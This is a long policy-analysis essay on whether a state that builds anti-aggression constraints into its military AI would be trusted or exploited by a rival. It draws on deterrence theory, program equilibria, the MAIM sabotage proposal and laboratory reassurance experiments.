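A disarming strike would have to destroy B's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and A could never test the whole operation. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance of them all working would be only 37 percent. B could respond to better AI by adding decoys and further isolating its command computers. If A built a perfect missile shield, B could smuggle small nuclear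 devices into A's cities in advance. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to build AI with general human-level ability, includes a condition that shows how sure A would have to be. In a nuclear standoff, an attacker breaks even when

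πV = (1 − π)D + I

Here π is the chance that the first strike disarms the enemy, V is the value of winning, D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I is a loss it bears either way. If V is 100, D is 1,000 and I is 10, A would have to be about 92 percent sure of success before it struck. If D is 10,000, that rises to 99 percent. For the AI race, however, the model makes an assumption that Fearon rejects, namely that the winner dominates absolutely and the loser has no second strike, so the winner faces no threat of retaliation.

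Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, could develop new weapons so fast that it might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They think the most likely route to such a lead is AI that designs its own successors, which could turn an advantage of a few months into a permanent one. They also think an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. They want states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes too close, and to support those threats with clear warnings, transparency and verification. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja rule out trust without considering whether a state could earn it by demonstrating restraint. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI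 Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could be dangerous, because it could allow one nuclear power to disarm another.

Much of this disagreement is about speed, because Fearon's countermeasures work only if B has time to adopt them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that construction of America's first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI sped up weapons research enough, an attacker might find ways to defeat such a submarine before its replacement existed. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken a state's ability to retaliate for a time, and that rushing to restore it would create its own dangers. He doubts that a leader would risk a surprise attack in the meantime, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

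Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written about AI and nuclear deterrence, take a position closer to Fearon's. Winter-Levy told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check even on states with very powerful technology. Their interviewer, Rodriguez, summarises their view that a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged, because the surviving weapons could still do terrible damage. They accept that very fast progress in AI could open windows of vulnerability before states had time to adapt.

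If Fearon is right, the constraint can more easily reassure a nuclear-armed B. A could not conquer B outright, so an aggressor could gain only something smaller, such as the border province. Fearon thinks AI could well help a state seize marginal territory like this, where a threat of nuclear retaliation is less credible. Because the gain would be smaller, a penalty far below 100 might be enough. His argument does not apply to a rival that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally to protect it with them.

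If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, reassurance is at its hardest but also its most valuable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to go to war before anyone wins. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, like the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt. But they assume that states put survival first, which leaves out an aggressor that would accept great risks for dominance.

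### How doubt lowers the bar

A's task is easier because B doesn't know which side of this dispute is right. Patell and Guest describe doubts about whether AI will let A dominate its rivals and whether A would want to, and each doubt reduces what B expects to lose by waiting.

In the game, B loses 200 by waiting if A gains the advantage and is an aggressor, and loses 30 by going to war. B should therefore wait as long as the chance of losing 200 is no more than 15 percent. The table shows how confident B would need to be that A is peaceful in order to wait, assuming A has no effective constraint and any aggressor with the advantage would exploit it.

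| Chance that A gains a decisive advantage | Belief that A is peaceful needed for B to wait |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 15% or less | None |

In the earlier example, seeing A install the constraint raised B's belief that A was peaceful from 0.3 to about 0.63. B would still attack if it were certain that A was heading for a decisive advantage. If B thought there was a 30 percent chance that A was heading for one, it would attack at a belief of 0.3 but wait at 0.63, so the signal would prevent an attack.

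Doubt can also push B's estimate too high. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can really do, and Sarah Kreps considers the long, ambiguous period before very advanced AI arrives the most dangerous. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. B's generals might see a demonstration of A's AI during such a period and conclude that their submarines were no longer safe. B's estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage could then jump from 15 percent to 50 without any change in A's real power, and a constraint that had been more than sufficient would no longer be enough.

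Horowitz also argues that nuclear states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are more confident that they can retaliate. B could therefore need less reassurance from A if it made its own nuclear forces harder to destroy. A would have to accept B's new submarines and mobile launchers as protection for B's deterrent, even though they could also be used in a first strike against A.

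## The argument that restraint invites exploitation

People who hold the deterrence model expect B to turn A's constraint against it. Their case has four premises:

1. B attacks when it expects war to be cheap. The constraint makes war cheaper, because B can prepare an invasion without fearing that A's AI will help A strike first.
2. A government that is ready to fight doesn't give up military options. B will therefore take the constraint as a sign that A will back down.
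3. B knows what A's system refuses. It can keep its aggression just short of what the system counts as an attack, or deceive the system about who attacked.
4. B has accepted no limit of its own, so it can strike when it likes while A has to wait.

If all four premises hold, B chooses the time, place and scale of the next war, and A has made that war more likely by trying to prevent it. But some are much stronger than others.

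### What an attack would cost B

A does give up some of its power to deter B from mobilizing. Before A installed the constraint, B had to worry that A would bomb its railway yards and airfields as soon as they began to fill with troops. Now B can mass its forces more openly, as long as it stays short of what A's designers chose to treat as an imminent attack.

But B also has to fear what A would do after an attack, and the constraint doesn't change that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B values the border province at 40. B would lose 100 if A fought back, which it thinks is 90 percent likely, and another 50 if an unconstrained A struck during the build-up, which it thinks is 20 percent likely. B's expected loss from the war is 90 + 10, or 100. The constraint lowers it to 90, which is still more than twice the province's value to B.

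The answer changes if A can fight back reliably only by striking first. A small country that keeps all its aircraft on two runways might have a 30 percent chance of hitting back after a surprise attack. Because it is so exposed, it would also be quicker to strike during the build-up, with perhaps a 60 percent chance of doing so. Without the constraint, B's expected loss is 60, with 30 from A's first strike and 30 from its retaliation, so B does not attack. With the constraint, the expected loss falls to 30 and the province is worth taking. The objection is sound for such a state, which should disperse its aircraft and harden its bases before it adopts any constraint.

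The Cold War offers some support for relying on retaliation. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that nuclear peace lasted because each superpower could still retaliate after absorbing a first strike, not because either constantly threatened to strike first. He accepts that both toyed with weapons and doctrines for escaping this mutual vulnerability.

Retaliation works less well against small attacks. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a limited or ambiguous attack below some uncertain threshold would carry little risk of a nuclear response. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous may be very hard to deter with threats of any kind. A would have this problem even without the constraint, but a system that requires proof before it helps would make it somewhat worse.

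### Does restraint look like weakness?

B has to judge both what A wants and what A would fight for. The constraint is evidence about what A wants. Whether B also treats it as evidence about A's willingness to fight depends on how people reason, and there is some evidence on this.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers, and threatened to put pressure on American forces in the region if Washington refused. Some respondents read that China had kept a similar agreement with Vietnam over another island chain for five years, and others read that it had later pressed Vietnam for more. The experiment also varied which country was militarily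 stronger in the region.

A record of restraint made respondents more confident in China's assurance that it would leave American forces alone if it got the islands. It had no measurable effect on how seriously they took the threat, and it made them about 13 percent less willing to resist. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so.

The experiment's result counts against the premise, though not decisively. The respondents were members of the public reading about an imaginary crisis, and the restraint they read about was keeping a bargain, which a sceptic could fairly distinguish from limiting one's own weapons. The experiment also concerned a state making a demand, whereas B would want to know whether A would resist one. Players in laboratory games often exploit pacifists, but a constrained A would fight back.

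A can also show resolve, for example by reinforcing its border garrison on the day it announces the constraint. B might still misread A, but A has fairly easy ways to correct the mistake.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

Restraint can even make A's threats work better. Thomas Schelling explained why in 1966, in a passage that Cebul and colleagues quote. The warning "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the person who hears it believes he won't be shot if he stops, because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

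Reid Pauly's article *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) examines the resulting "assurance dilemma", in which actions that make a state's threats more believable tend to make its promise of safety less believable. The conclusion of his book on the subject, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, gives an example from crime. In 2017 hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The threat was real, but victims had little reason to think that paying would bring their files back, and after a week only about 300 had paid.

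Pauly finds the same problem in the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan offered concessions in late August, and Franklin Roosevelt answered with two more conditions. When Japan offered more, Washington again refused. Japanese leaders came to believe that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose a war they knew they might well lose. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain that decision. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left. Historians working in Russian archives found that Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept this promise even without the secret American offer to remove missiles from Turkey. Pauly thinks the promise mattered more than the trade, though he describes this as a minority view.

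According to Pauly, the most reassuring threat is one that loses its force once the other side complies. A's constraint comes close to this. A's AI will help fight B only if B attacks, so A's warning to B is also an assurance. But A loses other threats. For example, it could not use the system to prepare an attack over B's weapons research, and a government that relies on such threats would consider that a serious loss.

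Promises have a poor record by comparison. In 2003 the United States and Britain persuaded Libya to give up its nuclear programme, partly by convincing Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack him afterwards. Eight years later they helped overthrow him, and North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

Assurance isn't always necessary. Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), conclude that threats are useful in a wide range of disputes because they can win a state a better bargain. States need assurances only where war would follow without them, either because they place too little value on a compromise or because power is shifting between them. A could do without the constraint if the balance of power between A and B were stable and what they were disputing were easy to divide, but AI is likely to shift that balance.

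Military AI could also undermine A's assurances. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that autonomy and speed may make threats more credible but destroy reassurance, if a state delegates decisions it cannot easily reverse or inflicts punishment too fast to halt. Pauly describes a case from May 1940, when a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and had the raid prepared to make his threat convincing. His order to hold off reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives on a city that was surrendering. A's system would therefore need to stop an attack as reliably as it refuses to begin an aggressive one.

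### Gaming a known rule

B can exploit a precise rule. In Mueller's account, an explicit red line lets an opponent safely come right up to it, while a vaguer threat might keep the opponent well away. Suppose A's system treats an advance of 10 kilometres as an attack. If B knows this, it can take 9 kilometres without triggering an AI-planned response.

If B knew only that the limit lay somewhere between 0 and 10 kilometres, with every point equally likely, it would have to take a risk. Say that B gains 1 for each kilometre it keeps and loses L if it crosses the limit. An advance of x kilometres is then worth, on average,

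x(1 − x/10) − L(x/10)

If L is 10, this comes to −x²/10, so B loses on average from any advance. If L is only 5, B does best by taking 2.5 kilometres, for an average gain of about 0.6 instead of a certain gain of 9.

But keeping the limit vague conflicts with verification, because inspectors who test the system thoroughly enough to trust it will probably find the limit. A peaceful B would also dislike not knowing which of its patrols might start a war.

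A could instead choose a simple rule with a wide margin, such as treating any armed crossing of the border as an attack. A crossing is easier to detect than an "imminent" attack, and B could not take any territory without unlocking A's system. But a lost patrol would also unlock it. A peaceful government would ignore the patrol, since the system permits a response without ordering one, but an aggressive government would have a pretext to attack. The rule would also not cover a blockade or a cyberattack on A's power grid.

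False evidence is harder to deal with. Either side may have reason to forge it, as with active shields. The designers have to decide how likely it must be that B attacked before the system will help. The figures below are invented, but any such system would involve this trade-off.

| How sure the system must be | Real attacks it fails to recognise at first | Forged attacks that unlock it |
|---|---|---|
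| 60% | 2 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| 80% | 10 in 100 | 15 in 100 |
| 95% | 30 in 100 | 3 in 100 |

A will want the first row and B the last. As a compromise, the system could help at once when it is more than 95 percent sure, refuse when it is less than 60 percent sure, and refer cases in between to human reviewers. But review takes time, and the reviewers are hard to choose. A's own officers are the most likely to have forged the evidence. B would find foreign reviewers more believable, but A would have to let outsiders delay its defence.

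Better sensors would improve both columns. Mueller considers the ability to trace covert attacks to their source plainly desirable, and that ability threatens nobody.

None of these measures closes the gap completely, and this premise is the strongest of the four. How much B gains from the gap depends on what A's forces can do while the system is still refusing. B gains some hours or days if A's officers can begin the defence themselves, but it may win the war if they have forgotten how to fight without the AI.

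### When only A accepts a limit

A peaceful A gives up less than the premise suggests, because it had no plans to conquer B. It still gives up some freedom to pre-empt an attack, and B gives up nothing in return. The obvious remedy is to make A's constraint depend on B's.

Under Kydd's payoffs, an aggressor gets 2 from exploiting a restrained rival, 1 if both hold back and 0 if neither does. If A stays constrained whatever B does, an aggressive B stays unconstrained because it gets 2 instead of 1. Making A's constraint lapse unless B also has one would lead B to accept a constraint, because B would then get 1 instead of 0.

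In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how such a condition could enforce itself. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the other before it acts. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 1. If one player submits something else in the hope of getting 2, the other's program will defect, and the player who switched will get 0 at best. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

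Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that any stable pair of moves in the ordinary game stays stable when programs simply play those moves. Letting programs read each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Requiring an exact copy is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with the same policy will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The paper constructs more robust programs that rely on what they can prove about each other's behaviour and can cooperate with many partners written differently. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that simulate their opponents, so that two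 opponents that behave alike get the same treatment.

Language models may be a more practical way to interpret an opponent's code than formal proof, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them for this purpose. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), populations of language-model agents that could read one another's programs settled into approximate program equilibria.

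States cannot yet copy this arrangement. In Tennenholtz's setting, the programs run on a shared machine, so the program a player submits is the one that acts. B has no guarantee that the model A discloses is the one A's forces use, and nobody can yet prove how a neural network will behave. B could simulate A's model only if it had a copy, and a copy would show B how A fights.

Cooper and colleagues note that program games can also describe institutions that are transparent to each other, which is closer to what states could manage. State A could pass a law under which its constraint lapses after a year unless inspectors certify a similar one in State B. A mistaken inspection might then end both constraints. A mutual limit would also be a weaker signal of A's intentions than a unilateral one.

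There is also a legal difficulty, since an unlawful attack on B doesn't become lawful just because B's AI is unconstrained. A could therefore keep the ban on conquest unconditional and bargain only over doubtful cases. For example, A could require near-certainty before its AI helps with a pre-emptive strike on a constrained B, but accept weaker evidence if B is unconstrained. B would then gain something by accepting constraints, and A would be less exposed if B refused.

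### Resilience or threatened sabotage

Anyone who accepts the exploitation argument needs an alternative to restraint. The best-known one for advanced AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence strategy proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project, by methods ranging from covertly sabotaging a training run to physically attacking data centres. The threat of this response should deter each state from making such a bid.

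RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China towards AI with general human-level ability, starting with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, which is a reason to take the temptation to exploit restraint seriously.

Mazarr doubts that the threat would be credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and nobody knows at what point to attack. A state might also race far enough ahead to be able to block the attack when it came, and each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

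Mueller adds that retaliation in kind might not deter sabotage. A state losing the race could be happy to lose its own weaker AI sector if its rival lost its stronger one.

MAIM also needs an assurance of the kind Schelling described. B will stop its project only if it believes that A won't sabotage the project anyway or win the race while B has stopped. Without an agreed threshold, B can't tell what would count as stopping. The doctrine also doesn't fit well with an anti-aggression constraint, because A's system should refuse to plan operations like a peacetime missile strike on B's data centres. A would need human planners or an unconstrained system to plan the strike, and B would have reason to wonder what else A might use them for.

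Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines restraint with protection. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, though Mazarr admits that promises alone would not remove either country's fears. Each would also collect better intelligence on the other's programmes and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which includes dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing society to function during disruption.

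In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Like Mazarr, they model their strategy on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

These strategies suit the constraint better than MAIM does, because resilience preserves A's ability to fight back after an attack, which reduces the loss from exploitation in the break-even sum. But Mueller points out that a state cannot maximise both protection, to deter attack, and vulnerability, to reassure its rival. If A's data centres can survive any attack, B has less power to punish A for removing the constraint. Mueller also finds, however, that most measures for protecting AI infrastructure add little offensive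 power, so B should fear them less than new missiles.

Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one state can dominate the rest. He concedes that a single, profound threshold would change the calculation. If one is coming, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, resilience could fail suddenly. States would then have stronger reasons to attempt sabotage, though the threat of it would be no more credible.

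### A disputed island

A dispute over a small island can test most of the exploitation argument. Suppose A has administered the island for forty years, but B also claims it. B lands sixty marines, who raise a flag without firing a shot, and A's government orders its AI to plan the island's recapture. This is defence if the island belongs to A, but an attack on B's territory if it belongs to B. The designers never told the AI who owns the island, so it produces no plan and asks for a ruling.

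Britain and Argentina disagreed in a similar way in 1982. Argentina said it was recovering its own territory when it seized the Falkland Islands, while Britain described its recapture of them, completed ten weeks later, as self-defence.

Delay helps B, which can use the time to bring in missiles and mines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the island is worth 10 to B and B loses 15 if A drives it off. If A can act within three days, it has an 80 percent chance of success, and B loses 10 on average by landing. If A needs two weeks, its chance falls to 30 percent, and B gains 2.5 on average. B is deterred only while A's chance of retaking the island is above 40 percent. A two-week argument over whether retaking the island counts as defence would therefore make the landing worthwhile.

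A's officers might be able to plan the recapture of one small island by hand. If they are fast enough, B gains nothing from the AI system's refusal. But A would be unwise to count on this when B can plan in minutes.

A better answer is to settle the question before installing the constraint. A could give the system a list of disputed places and the state that administers each, regardless of who has the better claim. If B seized a place listed under A, the system would treat retaking it as defence for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days. It would refuse to help A take any place listed under B. B could inspect the list and see that its own islands were safe from A's AI.

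B may reject the list because it favours whoever holds each place now, and both states might rush to occupy empty rocks before it takes effect. The 60-day limit prevents A from trying to reverse losses from decades ago, but B could wait it out, so the clock should stop while the two governments negotiate. B could also send fishermen instead of marines. The system might then help A's coastguard surround and remove them, but not help its navy shell them.

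The permission should also have a geographical limit. The system could plan operations on the island and in the waters around it, but not strikes on B's mainland unless B widened the war. A could then offer to take no further action if B's marines withdrew by Friday, and threaten an assault if they stayed. B would have more reason to believe the offer because A's system would not help to pursue the marines home. A's commanders would have to be able to recall the assault force until it landed, in case B accepted late.

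Without such a list, the deterrence model is right about the island. B could take it at little risk and might then try the next one. With the list, B would have to expect A to launch an AI-assisted assault within days, much as it would if A had no constraints.

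## Experiments on whether restraint is trusted or exploited

The exploitation argument assumes that people take advantage of an opponent who holds back. Researchers can test this in laboratory games. Because they decide which players want peace, they can check afterwards whether trust in those players was justified, and can do so more cleanly than a state ever could with a rival.

### A laboratory test of Kydd's game

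Yoder and Haynes paid 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, to play Kydd's two-round reassurance game at Purdue University. They ran 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each and collected 8,046 observations. For every game, a computer paired the players at random and made each a security seeker or an aggressor. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

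The second round had these payoffs:

| Outcome | Security seeker gets | Aggressor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | $0 | $0 |

These are the payoffs of Kydd's game described earlier, with 1 added and the result divided by 3, so nobody could lose money. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between the rounds, players saw their partner's move, guessed the partner's type for a prize of 50 cents and stated how confident they were.

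Players responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd predicted. Aggressors were most willing to fake cooperation at a weight of 0.2, much less so at 0.4, and less still at higher weights. Security seekers cooperated at a fairly steady rate up to 0.6 and less often above it. As a result, security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest weight but nearly 85 percent at the highest. Partners seem to have understood this, because their trust rose more when the cooperative move was riskier.

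These percentages give a rough idea of how much B could learn from A. If the three trust levels came up equally often, half of all players were security seekers. On that assumption, a security seeker was less than 1.5 times as likely as an aggressor to cooperate at the lowest weight, and more than five times as likely at the highest. If B initially put the probability that A was peaceful at 0.3, A's cooperation should raise it to less than 0.4 at the lowest weight and to about 0.7 at the highest.

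But many security seekers were afraid to make the most costly gesture, so pairs of security seekers did best at middling weights, as Kydd's theory implies. Their rate of mutual cooperation in the second round, averaged over the three trust levels, peaked at just over 40 percent at a weight of 0.6.

Kydd's model predicts far more cooperation than that. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and weight, it predicts that two security seekers will always cooperate in the second round. Yoder and Haynes had chosen favourable conditions after trial sessions in which trust was always one third produced little cooperation. Yet even when trust was two thirds, the cooperation rate never rose above 54 percent.

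The rate at which both players cooperate understates how trusting each one is, because one frightened player is enough to prevent mutual cooperation. If two security seekers each cooperated 73 percent of the time, independently of each other, both would cooperate only 53 percent of the time.

Low trust hindered cooperation more than Kydd's theory suggests. He argued that wary states need only begin with something smaller. In the laboratory, when trust was one third, 60 to 80 percent of the pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate in the second round, even at weights between 0.4 and 1. This counts against Kydd's claim that a suitable signal will always let security seekers reassure each other completely. Yoder and Haynes do not think it refutes his logic, since his model also has a narrower range of workable stakes when trust is low.

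### Players who expect the worst

Some players were so pessimistic that they reduced their own expected earnings. Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which a security seeker would have earned more by cooperating in the first round, given how the other players behaved. In those conditions, security seekers defected 43.4 percent of the time. With trust at two thirds and a weight of 0.6, for example, a security seeker could expect $0.91 from cooperating and $0.65 from defecting.

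Risk aversion may explain part of this, but the defectors also judged their partners less accurately. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for security seekers who had cooperated. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, and the cooperators 79 percent. Behaviour barely changed over a session, so practice didn't help.

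The gap between 0.189 and 0.254 could decide what B does. If B's belief that A was peaceful began at 0.3, the pessimists' increase of 0.189 would raise it to 0.49, and the cooperators' increase of 0.254 would raise it to 0.55. In Kydd's game, a peaceful B holds back its own programme only if this belief is above 0.5, so a pessimistic government would keep building after the same evidence that led another to stop.

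The experiment doesn't support the offensive realists' view that every state has to assume the worst, because many players in the same position took the risk. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of only some people, as Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw had found in an earlier experiment. *The Price of Peace*, a later survey experiment by Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, studies how reassurance is affected by motivated reasoning, the psychological bias of accepting evidence more readily when it suits what one already believes.

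Motivated reasoning would be a particular problem for an anti-aggression constraint because the evidence for the constraint is technical and incomplete. An official in B who is already sure that A is hostile can always say there might be a hidden trigger or a secret copy. It would help A to find out who in B makes the decision and what that person would accept as proof.

The laboratory game may exaggerate B's difficulty in one respect. Its players moved at the same time, so both had to risk exploitation before either had learned anything. If A installs its constraint alone, B can inspect it before deciding whether to slow down. But A must still make the first move knowing as little as the students did, and a good part of the failure in the laboratory came from security seekers who were unwilling to take that risk.

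### Whether the restrained player can hit back

Players who renounce force altogether do badly in some experiments. In *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965), players who faced a committed pacifist often exploited him.

Exploitation isn't inevitable, however. In *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, Reychler (1979) tested eight variables that might limit how violently or selfishly people treat a pacifist. Together the variables accounted for more than half of the opponents' behaviour. Pacifism tended to work best when the human distance between the two players was small. This is discouraging for A, because its rival's planners may know A mostly from satellite pictures and intelligence reports.

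Results are more encouraging when the restrained player also reciprocates. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen 1987) reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states. In both the laboratory and interstate studies, general reciprocity usually won an adversary's cooperation if combined with some unilateral cooperative moves to break out of mutual competition.

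These results differ largely because of retaliation, as a simple game illustrates. In a prisoner's dilemma from Santa Barbara's doctoral thesis (1972), each player gets 5 if both cooperate and loses 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator loses 10. Suppose B plays ten rounds against either a pacifist, who always cooperates, or a reciprocator, who cooperates first and then copies B's previous move.

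| What B does | B's total against a pacifist | B's total against a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | 50 | 50 |
| Defects throughout | 100 | −35 |
| Cooperates nine times, then defects | 55 | 55 |

Always defecting is B's best policy against the pacifist but its worst against the reciprocator. A state with an anti-aggression constraint is much closer to the reciprocator, because its AI never strikes first but does fight back. Experiments on pacifists are therefore a poor guide to how B would treat such a state.

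The bottom row of the table is the exception because B can defect safely in the last round, when the reciprocator has no further move. A surprise attack that destroyed A's ability to respond would be like a last round, and A's willingness to retaliate would not help it. The encouraging results therefore apply to A only if its forces can survive a surprise attack.

Reciprocity also has a weakness, which is why Patchen's review recommends unilateral moves too. Two reciprocators who have begun to defect will keep copying each other and lose 5 each in every round. To end this, A has to cooperate while B is still defecting, which leaves A with −10 instead of −5 for that round. B then cooperates in the next round. If A has gone back to copying B, it defects in that round, and the two take turns exploiting each other. If A cooperates again, both get 5, which is 10 more than A would get under mutual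 defection and more than recovers the 5 it gave up. Because one gesture is not enough, Charles Osgood's Cold War plan for gradual conciliation called for a series of them, announced in advance.

An anti-aggression constraint can serve as a lasting gesture of this kind, although it leaves A with fewer possible replies than B has. If B responded by building more AI weapons, A could build more of its own but could not have its AI plan a raid on B's factories.

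The ability to retaliate may not deter exploitation if retaliating is ruinous. Santa Barbara compares the prisoner's dilemma with the game of Chicken, which in his example has the same payoffs except that both players lose 20 if they both defect. Retaliating reduces a victim's loss from 10 to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it makes sense there, but it raises the loss from 10 to 20 in Chicken. Santa Barbara points out that a player who thinks the opponent is afraid of losing 20 may decide to exploit that fear. Cooperation may therefore not require less trust in Chicken, even though neither player should want to risk that loss.

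A dispute between two nuclear powers, A and B, over a small island could resemble the game of Chicken, because A might prefer losing the island to fighting for it. B would then care more about whether A's government would order a counter-attack than about whether A's AI could plan one.

### Whether voters punish a broken assurance

Voters could also hold A to its word if they disliked leaders who broke promises to foreign rivals. An audience cost is the support a leader loses by breaking a public commitment. To measure it in a survey, researchers typically describe a leader who makes a commitment, tell one group of respondents that the leader kept it and another that the leader broke it, and compare the two groups' approval of the leader. If 60 percent of the first group approved and 45 percent of the second, the audience cost would be 15 points.

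According to Yoder, experiments have found that assurances produce weaker audience costs than threats do, or none at all. He finds this unsurprising because the public tends to value a reputation for resolve, and so is more likely to punish a leader for making concessions than for showing strength. Voters who never liked a constraint would have little reason to punish a leader for dropping it.

Levy and colleagues in 2015 and Kai Quek in 2017 reported contrary results from experiments in which leaders could use audience costs to make an assurance believable. Yoder doubts that these results apply to long-term reassurance, because Takei and Paolino failed to replicate them in 2023 and because both original experiments simulated an acute crisis in which a state combined its assurance with a threat. Voters can follow a promise not to attack if the other side backs down this week more easily than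 a promise about how software will behave for years.

B can accept a less durable constraint if voters would punish a government for removing it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an aggressor copied the constraint unless the chance of still being bound by it was above 0.42. If voters would also inflict a loss of 10 on a government that removed the constraint, that threshold would fall to about 0.28. If the more sceptical experiments are right, B should assume that voters will not punish removal and require a chance above 0.42.

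Even voters who cared about a breach could punish the leader only if they knew about it. Leaders usually abandon public promises openly, but engineers could retrain a model in secret. The leader would then face an audience cost only if someone leaked the news, perhaps after the invasion had begun.

Allies are another possible audience. An ally might punish A for breaking its word to B, because the ally would begin to doubt A's promises to it. Yoder thinks this would happen only if A needed the ally and the ally had a believable alternative to A's protection. The ally would also have to disapprove of A's change of course, which is unlikely if it fears B too.

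People seem willing to credit a foreign state for past restraint, as Cebul and colleagues' survey showed, even if they won't enforce their own government's promises. So once the constraint has lasted some years, A may get more help from B's public than from its own.

### From students to governments

Governments may behave differently from students. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials have more practice with such problems and are probably at least as rational. If so, officials should also respond to the cost of a signal in the direction Kydd predicted. The students' low rates of cooperation are a less reliable guide to how officials would behave, since experienced officials might cooperate more. But many of the students were majors in a highly ranked economics programme, so they may have understood the game's incentives better than most people.

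In a comparison that Yoder and Haynes cite, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz found that military officers were less willing than students to do nothing and collected less information about the situation. B's officers might therefore inspect A's constraint less thoroughly than B's diplomats would and recommend a response sooner. But the comparison used stories about real-world problems, and officers might differ less from students in an abstract game.

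The stakes were also tiny. A player who cooperated alone in the second round ended up 33 cents worse off than if both had defected, while B's leaders could lose a province or their lives. Larger stakes might make them think harder about the evidence, but might also make them more like the 43 percent who defected when they should have cooperated.

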